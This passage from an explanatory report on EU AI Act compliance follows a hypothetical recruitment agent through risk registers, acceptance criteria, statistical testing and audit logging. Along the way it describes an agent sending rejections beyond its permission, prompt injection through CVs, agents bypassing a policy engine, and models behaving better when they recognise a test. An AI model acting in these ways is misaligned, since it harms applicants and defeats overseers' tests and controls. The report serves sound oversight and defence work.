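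The register below uses the same scales. Here a probability of 1 means the harm occurs less than once a year, 2 means up to 100 times a year, and 3 means more often. All the estimates are invented.

| Rank | Risk | Estimate | Probability | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misread language | 150 applicants a year wrongly fall below the cut-off | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | Unauthorised rejection | 30 applicants a year lose an interview | 2 | 4 | 8 |
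| 3 | Invented job condition | 10 applicants a year withdraw | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | Leak through a hidden instruction | One leak in five years, affecting 1,000 people | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The figure of 150 is based on the assumption that 3,000 of the 20,000 applicants write in a second language and 5% of them miss the cut-off because of it. The estimate for invented conditions is based on the assumption that the agent invents a condition in one of every 500 interviews, or 40 times a year, and that a quarter of those applicants withdraw. The Act's definition concerns the probability of harm, so the provider should rate the ten withdrawals, not the 40 false statements. Invented conditions get a lower severity rating because an applicant who rereads the advertisement may notice the mistake and apply again.

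Before release, a provider can get a little evidence for numbers like these from tests and similar products, but the estimate for the leak would be mostly guesswork. A useful register would therefore also record the evidence for each estimate, who made it, and which version of the agent it applies to.

### How multiplied scores mislead

Tables that combine probability and severity levels this way are called risk matrices. They are popular because they are cheap and quick to make, and people have to state their assumptions to use them. But the ranking can be badly wrong, as the leak shows. One leak of 1,000 files every five years affects 200 people a year on average, more than any other risk in the register. The leak has the same severity as misread language but ranks last, because the probability scale measures only how often something happens, not how many people it affects. Even at the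 maximum severity of 5, the leak would score 5 and still rank last.

Multiplying the levels is also a problem because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. Level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2. Suppose each level of severity is twice as bad as the one before, so that the five levels are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With no change in the facts, a leak at the top level would then score 16, the same as unauthorised rejection and well above the invented job condition, which would score 8.

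A small difference in an estimate can also have a large effect on the score near the boundary between two levels. If a new test lowered the estimated number of applicants the agent misreads each year from 150 to 95, the probability rating would fall from 3 to 2 and the score from 12 to 8. If the new estimate were 105, the score would stay at 12. A provider that wants a lower score therefore has a reason to look for ways to reduce the estimate by another ten applicants.

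A matrix also doesn't show who bears the harm. In the example, all 150 mistakes affect applicants writing in a second language, which may make the mistakes discriminatory. The score would still be 12 if they were spread evenly across all 20,000 applicants.

AESIA calls risk assessment "a qualitative and subjective exercise" and says the aim is to use the scale consistently, not to measure with numerical accuracy. That is a reasonable defence of using a matrix to sort a long list of risks, but a weaker defence of comparing the score with a numerical limit to decide whether a risk needs further measures, as the guide goes on to do. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and found that they also rely mostly on the assessors' judgement, which can bias the results.

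To avoid the worst errors, a provider should keep its scores together with estimates of how often each harm might happen, how many people it would affect each time and which groups those people belong to. It should also look separately at rare events that could hurt many people at once.

### Four experts rate a chatbot for children

The most detailed attempt to rate the ALTAI questionnaire for conversational agents also uses multiplied scores. In *Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children*, Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos (2022) wanted to find out which of ALTAI's 69 questions matter most when the user is a child. They were thinking mainly of voice assistants such as Alexa, which companies design for adults but children also use.

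Four experts from AI ethics, conversational agents and education rated the questions using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their disagreements and then revise their answers. They judged whether each question applies always, sometimes or never to children, and likewise to conversational agents. These answers, on a scale from 1 to 3, became the "likelihood". The experts also rated each question's relevance to children and to conversational agents as high, medium or low, and this became the "impact". Each expert gave 276 ratings. The share of similar answers rose from 74% before the discussion to 84% after it.

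The researchers averaged the ratings and combined them with two formulas:

Risk = Likelihood × Impact

Total Risk = Child Risk × Agent Risk

The child risk and the agent risk each range from 1 to 9, so the total ranges from 1 to 81. The table shows the five highest totals among ALTAI's 19 headings, followed by the two headings under accountability.

| ALTAI heading | Child likelihood | Child impact | Agent likelihood | Agent impact | Total risk |
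|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency | 2.15 | 3.00 | 2.87 | 2.93 | 54.24 |
| Privacy | 1.88 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 37.78 |
| Data governance | 1.81 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 33.26 |
| Avoidance of unfair bias | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.80 | 2.33 | 33.10 |
| Communication | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.33 | 2.50 | 32.81 |
| Risk management | 1.29 | 2.67 | 2.22 | 2.06 | 15.73 |
| Auditability | 1.00 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |

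Risk management ranks ninth and auditability fourteenth. Human agency ranks far higher, and the experts' comments suggest this is because they worried that children might think a talking device has feelings, become attached to it or believe whatever it says. One suggestion was to avoid having the device say sentences like "I am happy".

The experts also wanted developers to test agents with different children, including vulnerable ones, and to involve parents and teachers. They wanted children to be able to report problems themselves, in a way designed for them. They also wanted people to take responsibility for the system, and Escobar-Planas and colleagues suggest that audits could help with this. The experts recalled a case in which a game on a conversational agent took a dangerous challenge from the web and told a child to touch a plug with a coin. They recommended better risk management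 for agents that draw on unchecked sources.

The comments are more useful than the scores. The experts judged how far each question applies to children and how relevant it is, not how often or how badly children come to harm, but the formulas treat those judgements as risk. Auditability has a low total mainly because its child likelihood is 1.00, the minimum, which means the experts saw nothing in the questions that applies to children in particular. This doesn't mean an unaudited agent is safe for children. If the experts had decided that the questions always apply to children, the likelihood would have been 3.00 and the total 39.0, putting auditability second, above privacy.

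With so few raters, one person can also change the ranking. If one expert had answered "always" to both auditability questions while the other three still answered "never", the total would have been 19.5, and auditability would have moved from fourteenth place to eighth. Some ratings may be missing as well, since an average of 2.17 is possible when three experts rate two questions on a three-point scale, but not when four do.

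Escobar-Planas and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective is European and that the formula should perhaps give more weight to children than to the technology. They were surprised that societal and environmental well-being came last of the seven requirements. They suspect that ALTAI's questions about work lowered its score, and that questions about education, which all four experts said were missing, would have raised it. The ranking therefore depends partly on which questions the European expert group included in ALTAI.

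The study also predates current chatbots. It describes a traditional agent as a series of five modules, from speech recognition to speech output, with a dialogue manager that controls what the agent does. A current agent may use one language model to choose most of its actions and software tools to carry them out. The ratings can still help a developer see which ALTAI questions to adapt for children, but not which risks of a new agent to reduce first.

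### What newer catalogues add

Recent catalogues cover the dangers of giving agents tools and delegated authority. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) sort threats to agents in regulated finance into six categories: prompt injection, identity and authorisation, action auditability, tool abuse, data residency (where data may be stored), and policy enforcement at the system's boundaries. They draw on their experience deploying agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product.

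Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that it wrongly treats as authoritative. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in material that the agent will read, such as a CV. Guda and colleagues had a separate program extract only the necessary fields from each document, so that the agent never read the original. This reduced the danger, but an attacker could still put an instruction in one of the fields. The recruitment agent would be harder to protect this way because it needs to read applicants' own descriptions of their work.

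The identity and authorisation category helps explain how an agent might send rejections without permission. The company's access system was designed on the assumption that every user was an employee with a defined job. It had no procedure for limiting an agent's permissions to those a task required, so the agents' accounts could do far more than they needed to. A provider should therefore list excessive permissions as a hazard for the recruitment agent, even if the agent has never misused them.

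The catalogues that Guda and colleagues review also include threats that develop over time. A tool's behaviour may change after an organisation approves it, or an attacker may plant something in an agent's memory that affects later sessions. A provider that assesses one interview at a time could miss both.

Some of the most serious failures in the credit project involved no attacker. The agents kept retrieving an outdated policy, so they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Staff also could not match the system's logged tool calls to the decisions they led to. Internal auditors found these problems after simulated attacks had missed them. The recruitment agent could fail in the same way if it kept scoring applicants against last year's job description.

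This evidence comes from one project, described by people who worked on it, and does not show how common such failures are elsewhere. A provider relying only on a security catalogue would also probably miss the nurse who lost 15 points for using simple sentences. The provider needs to look for hazards from the applicant's point of view as well as the attacker's, and to add any that incidents reveal after release.

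## Deciding which risks are acceptable, testing and reducing them

A risk register lists the harms a system could cause but does not set how much of each risk is acceptable. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider must reduce each risk until the remaining, or residual, risk "is judged to be acceptable". The combined residual risk must also be judged acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text of the law, sets no acceptable level and does not specify who makes the judgement, though in practice the provider makes it.

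### Setting the criteria

Risk acceptability criteria are the rules, set in advance, that a provider uses to decide whether it may accept a residual risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228 would require every provider to have "objective criteria", one set for individual risks and another for the overall risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A criterion can be objective and still be lax. For example, a limit of 500 unfair rejections a year is easy to check but could still be too high.

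Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider itself has defined beforehand. A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of interviews that end in an unauthorised rejection, and the threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail.

For the recruitment agent, the criteria might look like this. As before, all the figures are invented.

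| Risk | Criterion | Estimate before further measures |
|---|---|---|
| Misread language | Fewer than 1 in 100 second-language applicants wrongly fall below the cut-off | 1 in 20 |
| Unauthorised rejection | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 interviews | 1 in 670 |
| Invented job condition | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants withdraw because of one | 1 in 2,000 |
| Leak through a hidden instruction | The software gives the agent no way to send one applicant's file to anybody else | One leak in five years |

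The third risk already meets its criterion, but the provider may still have to reduce it. Article 9 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", and the provider could feasibly have the agent quote job conditions only from the advertisement.

Official guidance may eventually narrow the provider's freedom. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only how systems are classified, and that guidance on the duties themselves was still to come.

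### Reducing the risks and judging what remains

Article 9 puts the measures in order of preference. The provider first tries to remove or reduce a risk through the system's design. It then adds protective controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It also gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

For the agent that emails a rejection when the calendar is full, the provider could redesign the email tool so that it sends only fixed messages, none of which is a rejection. If that isn't possible, the provider could hold every unusual email until a recruiter approves it. The weakest measure would be a warning in the manual that the agent sometimes rejects people, because a busy recruiter would have to remember it at the right time.

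Adding "never reject anyone" to the agent's instructions is a weak design measure. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely without preventing it. Removing a permission prevents the action but also blocks the legitimate uses of that permission.

Measures can also conflict, and Article 9 requires the provider to consider their combined effects. For instance, to check whether the agent treats second-language applicants fairly, the provider needs to identify them, which means collecting more personal data.

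Suppose that after all the measures, 25 applicants a year still miss the cut-off because of their language, two receive an unauthorised rejection and five withdraw over an invented condition. Each figure meets its criterion. The overall judgement covers all 32 people and whether the same applicants bear several of the risks. Someone who writes in a second language, for example, may also be less likely to notice that a job condition is wrong. The overall judgement also guards against a provider dividing "wrong low scores" into ten separate causes, each small enough to pass.

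If the residual risk is too high, the provider has to add measures, narrow the system's intended purpose or keep it off the market. For example, it could have recruiters interview second-language applicants instead of the agent until the agent improves.

### Who should set the level?

While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that companies and standards bodies should not decide alone which risks are acceptable. How much discrimination or loss of privacy people should bear in return for a useful system is a political question. Standards bodies consist mostly of technology industry insiders, have little experience with human rights and leave little room for civil society. Providers have a commercial interest in resolving doubts as cheaply as possible.

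The draft standard tells providers to take account of the "state of the art", which CEN-CENELEC explains as what people currently and generally accept as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned that if good practice means whatever the leading companies do, the acceptable level of risk can rise because those companies are in a hurry. In January 2023, for example, competition from OpenAI led Google to announce that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it was willing to accept.

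Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted affected groups to have a say in which risks are acceptable, and a regulator with political legitimacy to make or at least guide those judgements. The European Parliament had proposed involving "experts and external stakeholders" where relevant, but the final Article 9 omits those words. The provider of the recruitment agent can therefore set its criteria without consulting applicants.

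A related dispute is over whether providers may consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risks. The Commission's original proposal required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". For medical devices, the Commission had already interpreted that phrase as leaving no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop, since manufacturers can always add another precaution. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the strict rule encouraged companies to hide their trade-offs.

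They preferred "as low as reasonably practicable", a test from British safety law. It allows a company to refuse a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose recruiters could rescue 100 of the 150 misread applicants by rereading the 1,000 applications just below the cut-off, at ten minutes each. That is about 167 hours a year, or 100 minutes for each applicant rescued. An employer would struggle to call this grossly disproportionate. A plain comparison of costs and benefits might lead to a different conclusion, depending on the value assigned to a fair chance of a job.

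The final phrase, "in as far as technically feasible", closely follows Parliament's version. But Parliament had also wanted providers to weigh precautions against a system's benefits, which the final article doesn't mention. Some legal scholars read cost-benefit analysis into the words "appropriate" and "acceptable" and into the Act's aim of supporting innovation, but *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Until a court decides, a provider that rejects a precaution as too expensive should at least write down the calculation.

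### Can a benefit outweigh a fundamental right?

Some scholars object to the idea of an acceptable amount of harm to fundamental rights. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes thresholds for such harm as normative and political decisions, and argues that some residual effects on human rights are intolerable because they could push people below a minimum of dignity. On this view, lawmakers should identify the situations in which no trade-off is allowed before anyone calculates the risks.

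Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think that protecting rights is compatible with quantifying risk. Courts already weigh rights against other interests and sometimes assign them a monetary value. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to someone whose data it had transferred unlawfully. An assessor can still rank one interference as worse than another where money is a poor measure, as with free expression or democracy. Purpose also matters under the Act, which generally bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons.

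They propose that an assessor first ask how seriously a system interferes with a right, and only then consider probability. If the interference reaches the core of a right, they treat the harm as always outweighing the system's purpose. Unlike scores that multiply severity by probability, this method keeps rare but terrible harms in view. It would also stop the recruitment agent's provider from arguing that faster answers for 19,850 applicants make up for unfair rejections of the other 150. But someone would still have to decide whether 25 such rejections are acceptable, because the method doesn't set a limit.

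Standards writers reasonably object to fixed levels because no single number suits every high-risk use. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for allocating training places could be intolerable in one that assesses asylum claims, and a fairness measure that works for one use may mislead in another. This objection is much weaker when levels are set separately for each use. A regulator could set a maximum gap between groups for hiring tools, or at least require providers to publish the criteria they chose, so that employers could compare them.

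Gasiola and colleagues warn that if the method is left open, providers may engage in "risk hacking", choosing whichever interpretation makes their system look safest. One way to do this is to choose which event to measure. If the agent sends an unauthorised rejection in 1 of 1,000 interviews, the risk in any one interview is 0.1%, but the probability of at least one in a year of 20,000 interviews is practically 100%. Providers can also treat a failure that nobody has observed as having zero probability, which rewards them for testing very little.

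### How many tests are enough?

A cautious provider instead uses an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the results. Suppose the true rate of unauthorised rejections is 1 in 1,000. The probability of seeing none in *n* independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is 2,995. So about 3,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Fifty tests without a failure show only that it is below about 1 in 17, at the same confidence level.

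Passing this test would still allow up to 20 unauthorised rejections a year. Statistics can't determine whether 20 is acceptable.

A provider can allow for one or two failures and still reach the same conclusion, but it needs to run more tests. The table shows how many for each case. The last column gives the chance that a fairly good agent, with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, would pass.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that the better agent passes |
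|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 53% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 65% |

The shortest test would therefore fail an agent three times better than required almost two times out of three. A provider may be tempted to start with 3,000 tests and add more whenever the agent fails one. But the provider should choose a row before testing begins, because using the three rows one after another in this way would give an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 about a 9% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

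The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. Developers commonly write a scenario, such as a full calendar, and produce ten variants with different names and wording. An agent that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others too, so developers learn less from the tenth than from the first. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7. The 3,000 tests then count as about 810. With no failures, they show only that the rate is below about 1 in 270, which would allow 74 unauthorised rejections a year.

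To get back to the original result, the provider would need 11,100 tests of this kind, or 3,000 independent scenarios. The correction is approximate, and the correlation can't be estimated from a run with no failures, so the provider has to use other data, such as the failures of earlier versions.

The limit also depends on how accurately the transcripts are checked. If the person or program checking them misses one failure in five, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of 1 in 800. All these figures apply only to interviews like those in the test. Tests with polite, fluent applicants, however many there are, won't show how the agent treats someone who is angry or writes in fragments.

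### When risk builds up over a sequence of actions

An agent with tools can fail at each action, and the risks add up. Suppose the recruitment agent takes eight actions in an interview, including reading the file, writing the score and booking a slot, and each goes wrong once in 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, about 0.8% of interviews will contain at least one, or roughly 160 a year. A provider that tested each tool separately and found every one within its 1-in-1,000 limit would miss this combined risk, so it needs to test complete interviews.

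Some failures arise from a sequence of actions that are each permitted. For example, an agent that is allowed to read applicants' files and send email could email the contents of one applicant's file to another applicant. Ordinary access controls can't distinguish this from normal work, because they check whether the agent may use a tool, usually without checking what it did earlier.

Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose checking each action against the agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far on a task. Before the agent acts, a separate program called a policy engine applies a set of rules. Each rule gives a score from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the probability that the next action breaks it. The engine combines the scores as follows:

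Step score = 1 − (1 − first rule's score) × (1 − second rule's score) × …

When the agent tries to send data outside the organisation, one of their rules gives a score equal to the sensitivity of the most sensitive data it has read, divided by the top of the scale. Another rule's score rises with the number of steps taken. Suppose the recruitment agent has read an ordinary application, with a sensitivity of 2 out of 10, has used 20 of its 200 permitted steps, and now tries to email the applicant a confirmation. The rules give 0.2 and 0.1, and the combined score for the email is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the agent had also opened another applicant's medical certificate, with a sensitivity of 8, the combined score for the same email would be 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82.

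Depending on the score, the engine lets the action through, pauses it (for example, to get a human's approval) or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation chooses the cut-offs. Blocking every action that scores above 0.8 would stop the second email, but it would also stop a harmless confirmation to an applicant who had attached a medical certificate to her own application, because the rule doesn't depend on whose data the agent read.

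All of an organisation's agents share one risk budget. The organisation tries to get as much useful work from them as possible while keeping the sum of the expected scores at the last step of each task below a limit, B. If B is 0.1 and three interviews are about to end with scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the total is 0.09 and all three may finish. A fourth interview with a score of 0.05 would raise the total to 0.14, which is over the budget. Kaptein and colleagues leave it to the organisation to decide which one to stop.

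The idea is attractive because it applies an acceptability criterion while the agent works, and an auditor could recalculate each decision from the engine's records. But it is a concept without experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which makes the product they use as an illustration.

The main difficulty is that the scores are not yet probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's product treats them as signs of severity, because there isn't enough data on actual violations to calibrate them. In the example, the score of 0.28 can't mean that 28% of ordinary confirmation emails break the rules. Adding up these scores and comparing the total with a budget gives a false impression of precision. Having more rules makes this worse, since ten rules that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40.

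The budget can also permit far more violations than it seems to. Kaptein and colleagues define a B of 0.1 as an expected 0.1 violating tasks finishing "at any moment". If interviews finished in half-hourly batches, day and night, a limit of 0.1 per batch would permit about 1,750 violating interviews a year. Because only the last step's score counts, an interview could include a dubious email and still add almost nothing to the total if it ended with a routine database entry. A provider would do better to set a yearly limit and record the highest score in each interview as well as the last.

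An agent that can write and run code might bypass the engine. Its behaviour may also drift in steps that each stay below the cut-offs. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan their way around the rules. They considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but fragile. They recommend running new rules without enforcement at first, to see how often the rules would interrupt legitimate work.

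### Signs of weak testing

A threshold dated later than the test results is a common sign that the provider chose it to fit them. If the agent wrongly rejected 0.9% of test applicants and the provider then set a limit of 1%, the limit is not a real test because the agent had already met it. Dated, unalterable versions of the criteria and the test plan make this easy to spot. A provider may have good reasons to change a threshold, but it should record them and run new tests.

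An average failure rate can hide harm to a group. The 150 misread applicants are only 0.75% of the 20,000, so the agent would meet an overall limit of 1% while wrongly rejecting one in 20 people who write in a second language. A test with no failures can also hide such harm. If 15% of 3,000 test interviews involve these applicants, the provider has only 450 tests of that group, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 150. All 20 of the yearly failures that the overall result leaves possible could be in this group. The provider should set a criterion for each group it has reason to worry about and run enough tests to check it.

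Tests may also cover less than the agent does. A provider that reads only the agent's replies may see a polite goodbye and miss the rejection the agent sent through its email tool. Short scripted conversations won't show whether the agent stops following its instructions after 40 messages, or whether an applicant can gradually talk it into a higher score. The test report should therefore list the agent's enabled tools, its permissions and the length of the conversations, next to the same details from real use.

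Finally, some models can recognise a test and behave better than they would in normal use. An applicant called Test Candidate 14, a calendar with no real meetings and an email address that leads nowhere are all signs of a test. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because the model may recognise all 3,000. The provider can make its tests more realistic and compare the results with transcripts of real interviews. Article 9 also allows tests in real-world conditions, but the agent then deals with real applicants, who can miss out on a job because of its mistakes.

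## Keeping records from which an agent's actions can be reconstructed

Tests run before release cannot explain what an agent later did to a particular person. If an applicant disputes a rejection, the employer needs a record of her interview and of everything the agent did with its tools. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires both logs and technical documentation, which is the provider's written account of how the system works and how it complies with the Act.

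### What the AI Act requires

| Article | Who | Duty | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write the technical documentation before marketing the system and keep it up to date | See Article 18 |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | See Articles 19 and 26 |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation and related compliance papers available to the authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
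| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | The same |

The Omnibus changed only one of these provisions, Article 11, to let small mid-caps use the simplified form, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. Both six-month minimums apply unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

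artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events that help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, so the recruitment agent's provider has to work out what its own logs should contain. Logs for biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

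The retention periods for logs and technical documentation are poorly matched. An applicant may first learn in the eighth month that an agent, not a recruiter, rejected her. By then the employer may have lawfully deleted the log, even though the technical documentation must be kept for more than nine more years. That documentation would show how the agent was supposed to score applicants, but not how it scored her.

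Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", which leaves another gap. If the language model runs on its developer's servers, the developer's own records of each request may fall outside both articles. The provider would have to secure access to them in its written agreement with the developer.

Article 12 is also about what the system can do. An employer that switched logging off would have no logs to keep. It would probably breach its separate duty to follow the instructions for use, but only if they tell it to leave logging on. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, so a careful provider would include an instruction to leave logging on.

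### The logging standards

Two standards, both unfinished in September 2026, would supply more detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, is designed for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and adds requirements specific to Article 12.

In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. Both were still in the approval process in late September, according to the references in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026). prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the high-risk rules apply to the recruitment agent. Even after publication, it will give a presumption of compliance only once the EU has cited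 it in the Official Journal.

The international standard prescribes no fixed format. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier draft, explains that a system should make log entries during routine operation, when automated checks run and when a person intervenes. After an error, the log should show what failed, whether the system tried again, what it did instead and whom it notified. These details matter for the recruitment agent because its unauthorised rejections begin with an ordinary booking error caused by a full calendar.

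Under CEN's draft, even an expected change that does not happen counts as an event. If the agent should alert a recruiter whenever the calendar is full, the log should record a missing alert. The provider has to plan for this, because software doesn't normally record what it failed to do.

The draft also requires the provider to keep logs of an irreversible harm until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Losing out on a job is often irreversible in practice because the employer hires someone else, so six months could be too short for the recruitment agent.

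CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the marketed version and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing why the agent gave an applicant a particular score, which the applicant might want to know.

### A log entry for one action

Suppose the provider never limited the recruitment agent's email tool to fixed messages. In March 2028 the agent emails a rejection to an applicant who scored above the cut-off. A good log entry for that email might look like this.

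| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 |
| Session | Interview 11873, action 8 |
| Model and prompt version | Language model 4.2, interview instructions 17, tool definitions 9 |
| Input | Applicant's last message: "Any day next week is fine." Score 74, cut-off 60 |
| Retrieved documents | Recruiters' calendar for 20–24 March, with no free slots; guide to applicant emails, 2026 edition |
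| Tool call and parameters | Send email; recipient: the applicant; text: "Unfortunately, we cannot take your application further." |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message at 10:42:08 |
| Authorising person | None for this email. The agent used a standing permission for booking confirmations, which the head of recruitment had approved on 7 January |
| Outcome | Added on 3 April: the applicant had no interview, and the employer filled the job on 31 March |

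Version numbers are useful only if the provider has kept the texts they refer to, since version 17 of the instructions, for example, may be out of date by the time someone complains. The version of the tool definitions also matters, because the model is given these definitions to explain what each tool is for.

Nobody knows the outcome at 10:42 on 14 March, so the employer has to add it later as a new entry with the same session number. Changing the old entry would undermine the log as evidence.

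An audit record can easily omit the tool's parameters. Zhao examines a draft on managing AI agents' identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action an agent requested but omit details such as the recipient. An entry that met only this minimum would show that the recruitment agent sent an email, but not that the email was a rejection.

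### Reconstructing a disputed rejection

The applicant complains on 3 April, and a member of the employer's compliance staff looks up interview 11873. Her score was 14 points above the cut-off, so it was not why she was rejected. In action 7, the agent tried to book an interview but failed because the calendar was full. It then opened the 2026 guide to applicant emails, under which recruiters had to close applications when no slots remained. Under the current edition, they have to offer a place on a waiting list instead. Seconds after opening the guide, the agent sent the rejection without a recruiter's approval.

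The log shows that the agent retrieved the old guide before it wrote the email, but not that the guide caused the email. To test this, the provider can rerun the same situation with the same model and instructions. Because the model's answers vary, the provider can do this 50 times with each edition of the guide. If the agent rejects the applicant in 46 of the 50 runs with the old guide and in one with the new, the old guide is very probably the main cause. The employer can then delete it and search the log for other applicants whom the agent emailed after reading it.

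If the record had no field for retrieved documents, the employer could still see that the agent sent an unauthorised rejection, but not why. It might blame the model and have the provider rewrite the interview instructions, while the old guide stayed in place and caused another rejection. The employer would also lose the quickest way to find the other applicants affected.

If the field for the authorising person is missing instead, nobody can tell from the entry whether a recruiter approved the rejection, because every other field would be the same either way. If a recruiter did approve it, the employer has to ask that person for reasons; otherwise, the agent exceeded its permission. The log should therefore contain the word "none" when nobody approved an action, because an empty field could also mean that the software failed to record an approval.

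*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes records that let an investigator repeat a decision from records that let the investigator judge it. In one example, a fraud model scores a payment 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators then have to judge whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of payment, so they need the threshold and the reasons for it as well as the score. The recruitment agent's log needs the cut-off for the same reason, and because the employer sets it in a separate system and may later change it.

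Solozobov's schema has three levels of record: a light one with only the required fields, a middle one that adds shortened context and logic, and a full one. The lighter records save storage and may be enough for watching trends, but they work poorly for investigating complaints. If the employer kept full records for only one interview in ten, there would be no full record of the interview for about nine in ten complainants.

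### The Singapore Consensus and records split across agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a May meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles. They define it as the requirement that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards.

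Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also record the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it, although a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached an output. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and set up alerts.

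The report also recommends OpenAI's idea of a list of actions that users can check afterwards, so that they need not approve each step in advance. For the recruitment agent, this could be a page showing recruiters every email, booking and score. Someone glancing at it on 14 March might have noticed a rejection next to a score of 74.

Bengio and colleagues see regulators and standards bodies converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This slightly overstates the EU's requirements, since Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording and an appropriate level of traceability but does not mention tamper evidence.

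Reconstruction becomes harder when several agents share the work. Suppose the provider splits the recruitment agent into one agent that interviews, another that scores and a third, from a different company, that books the slots. The same application might appear as interview 11873 in the interviewer's log, case 5521 in the scorer's and request 90-17 in the scheduler's. The two companies keep their logs for different periods, and their clocks differ by a few seconds. When several interviews run at once, an investigator may be unable to tell which applicant a failed booking belongs to.

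The usual remedy is a correlation identifier, a number that the first agent creates and every other agent copies into its entries, which all the companies have to agree to use. Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that hands out work to the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. In the example this is the provider. If the employer connected the recruitment agent to a scheduling agent of its own, the responsibility would pass to the employer, which might not realise it. Some systems create agents for a single task and delete them minutes later, so the log also needs an identifier for each of these agents.

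An identifier can't restore information that one agent never passed on. If the interviewer sends the scorer only a summary, the scorer's log won't contain the applicant's own words. Someone investigating whether the agent misread her simple sentences would also need the interviewer's log.

Solozobov calls this problem evidence fragmentation and describes two others. One is that there may be no single step that counts as the decision, because each agent contributed a part. The other is that each company can blame another's agent. Solozobov compared four kinds of decision system against six properties of a good record. Systems that follow fixed rules can supply five by design, whereas agent systems supply none in full. This result comes from a theoretical comparison using Solozobov's own schema, which no one tested on real logs. A single agent with the log entry shown above could probably do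 much better, so the result is more convincing as a warning about chains of agents from several companies.

### Logs that cannot support a legal finding

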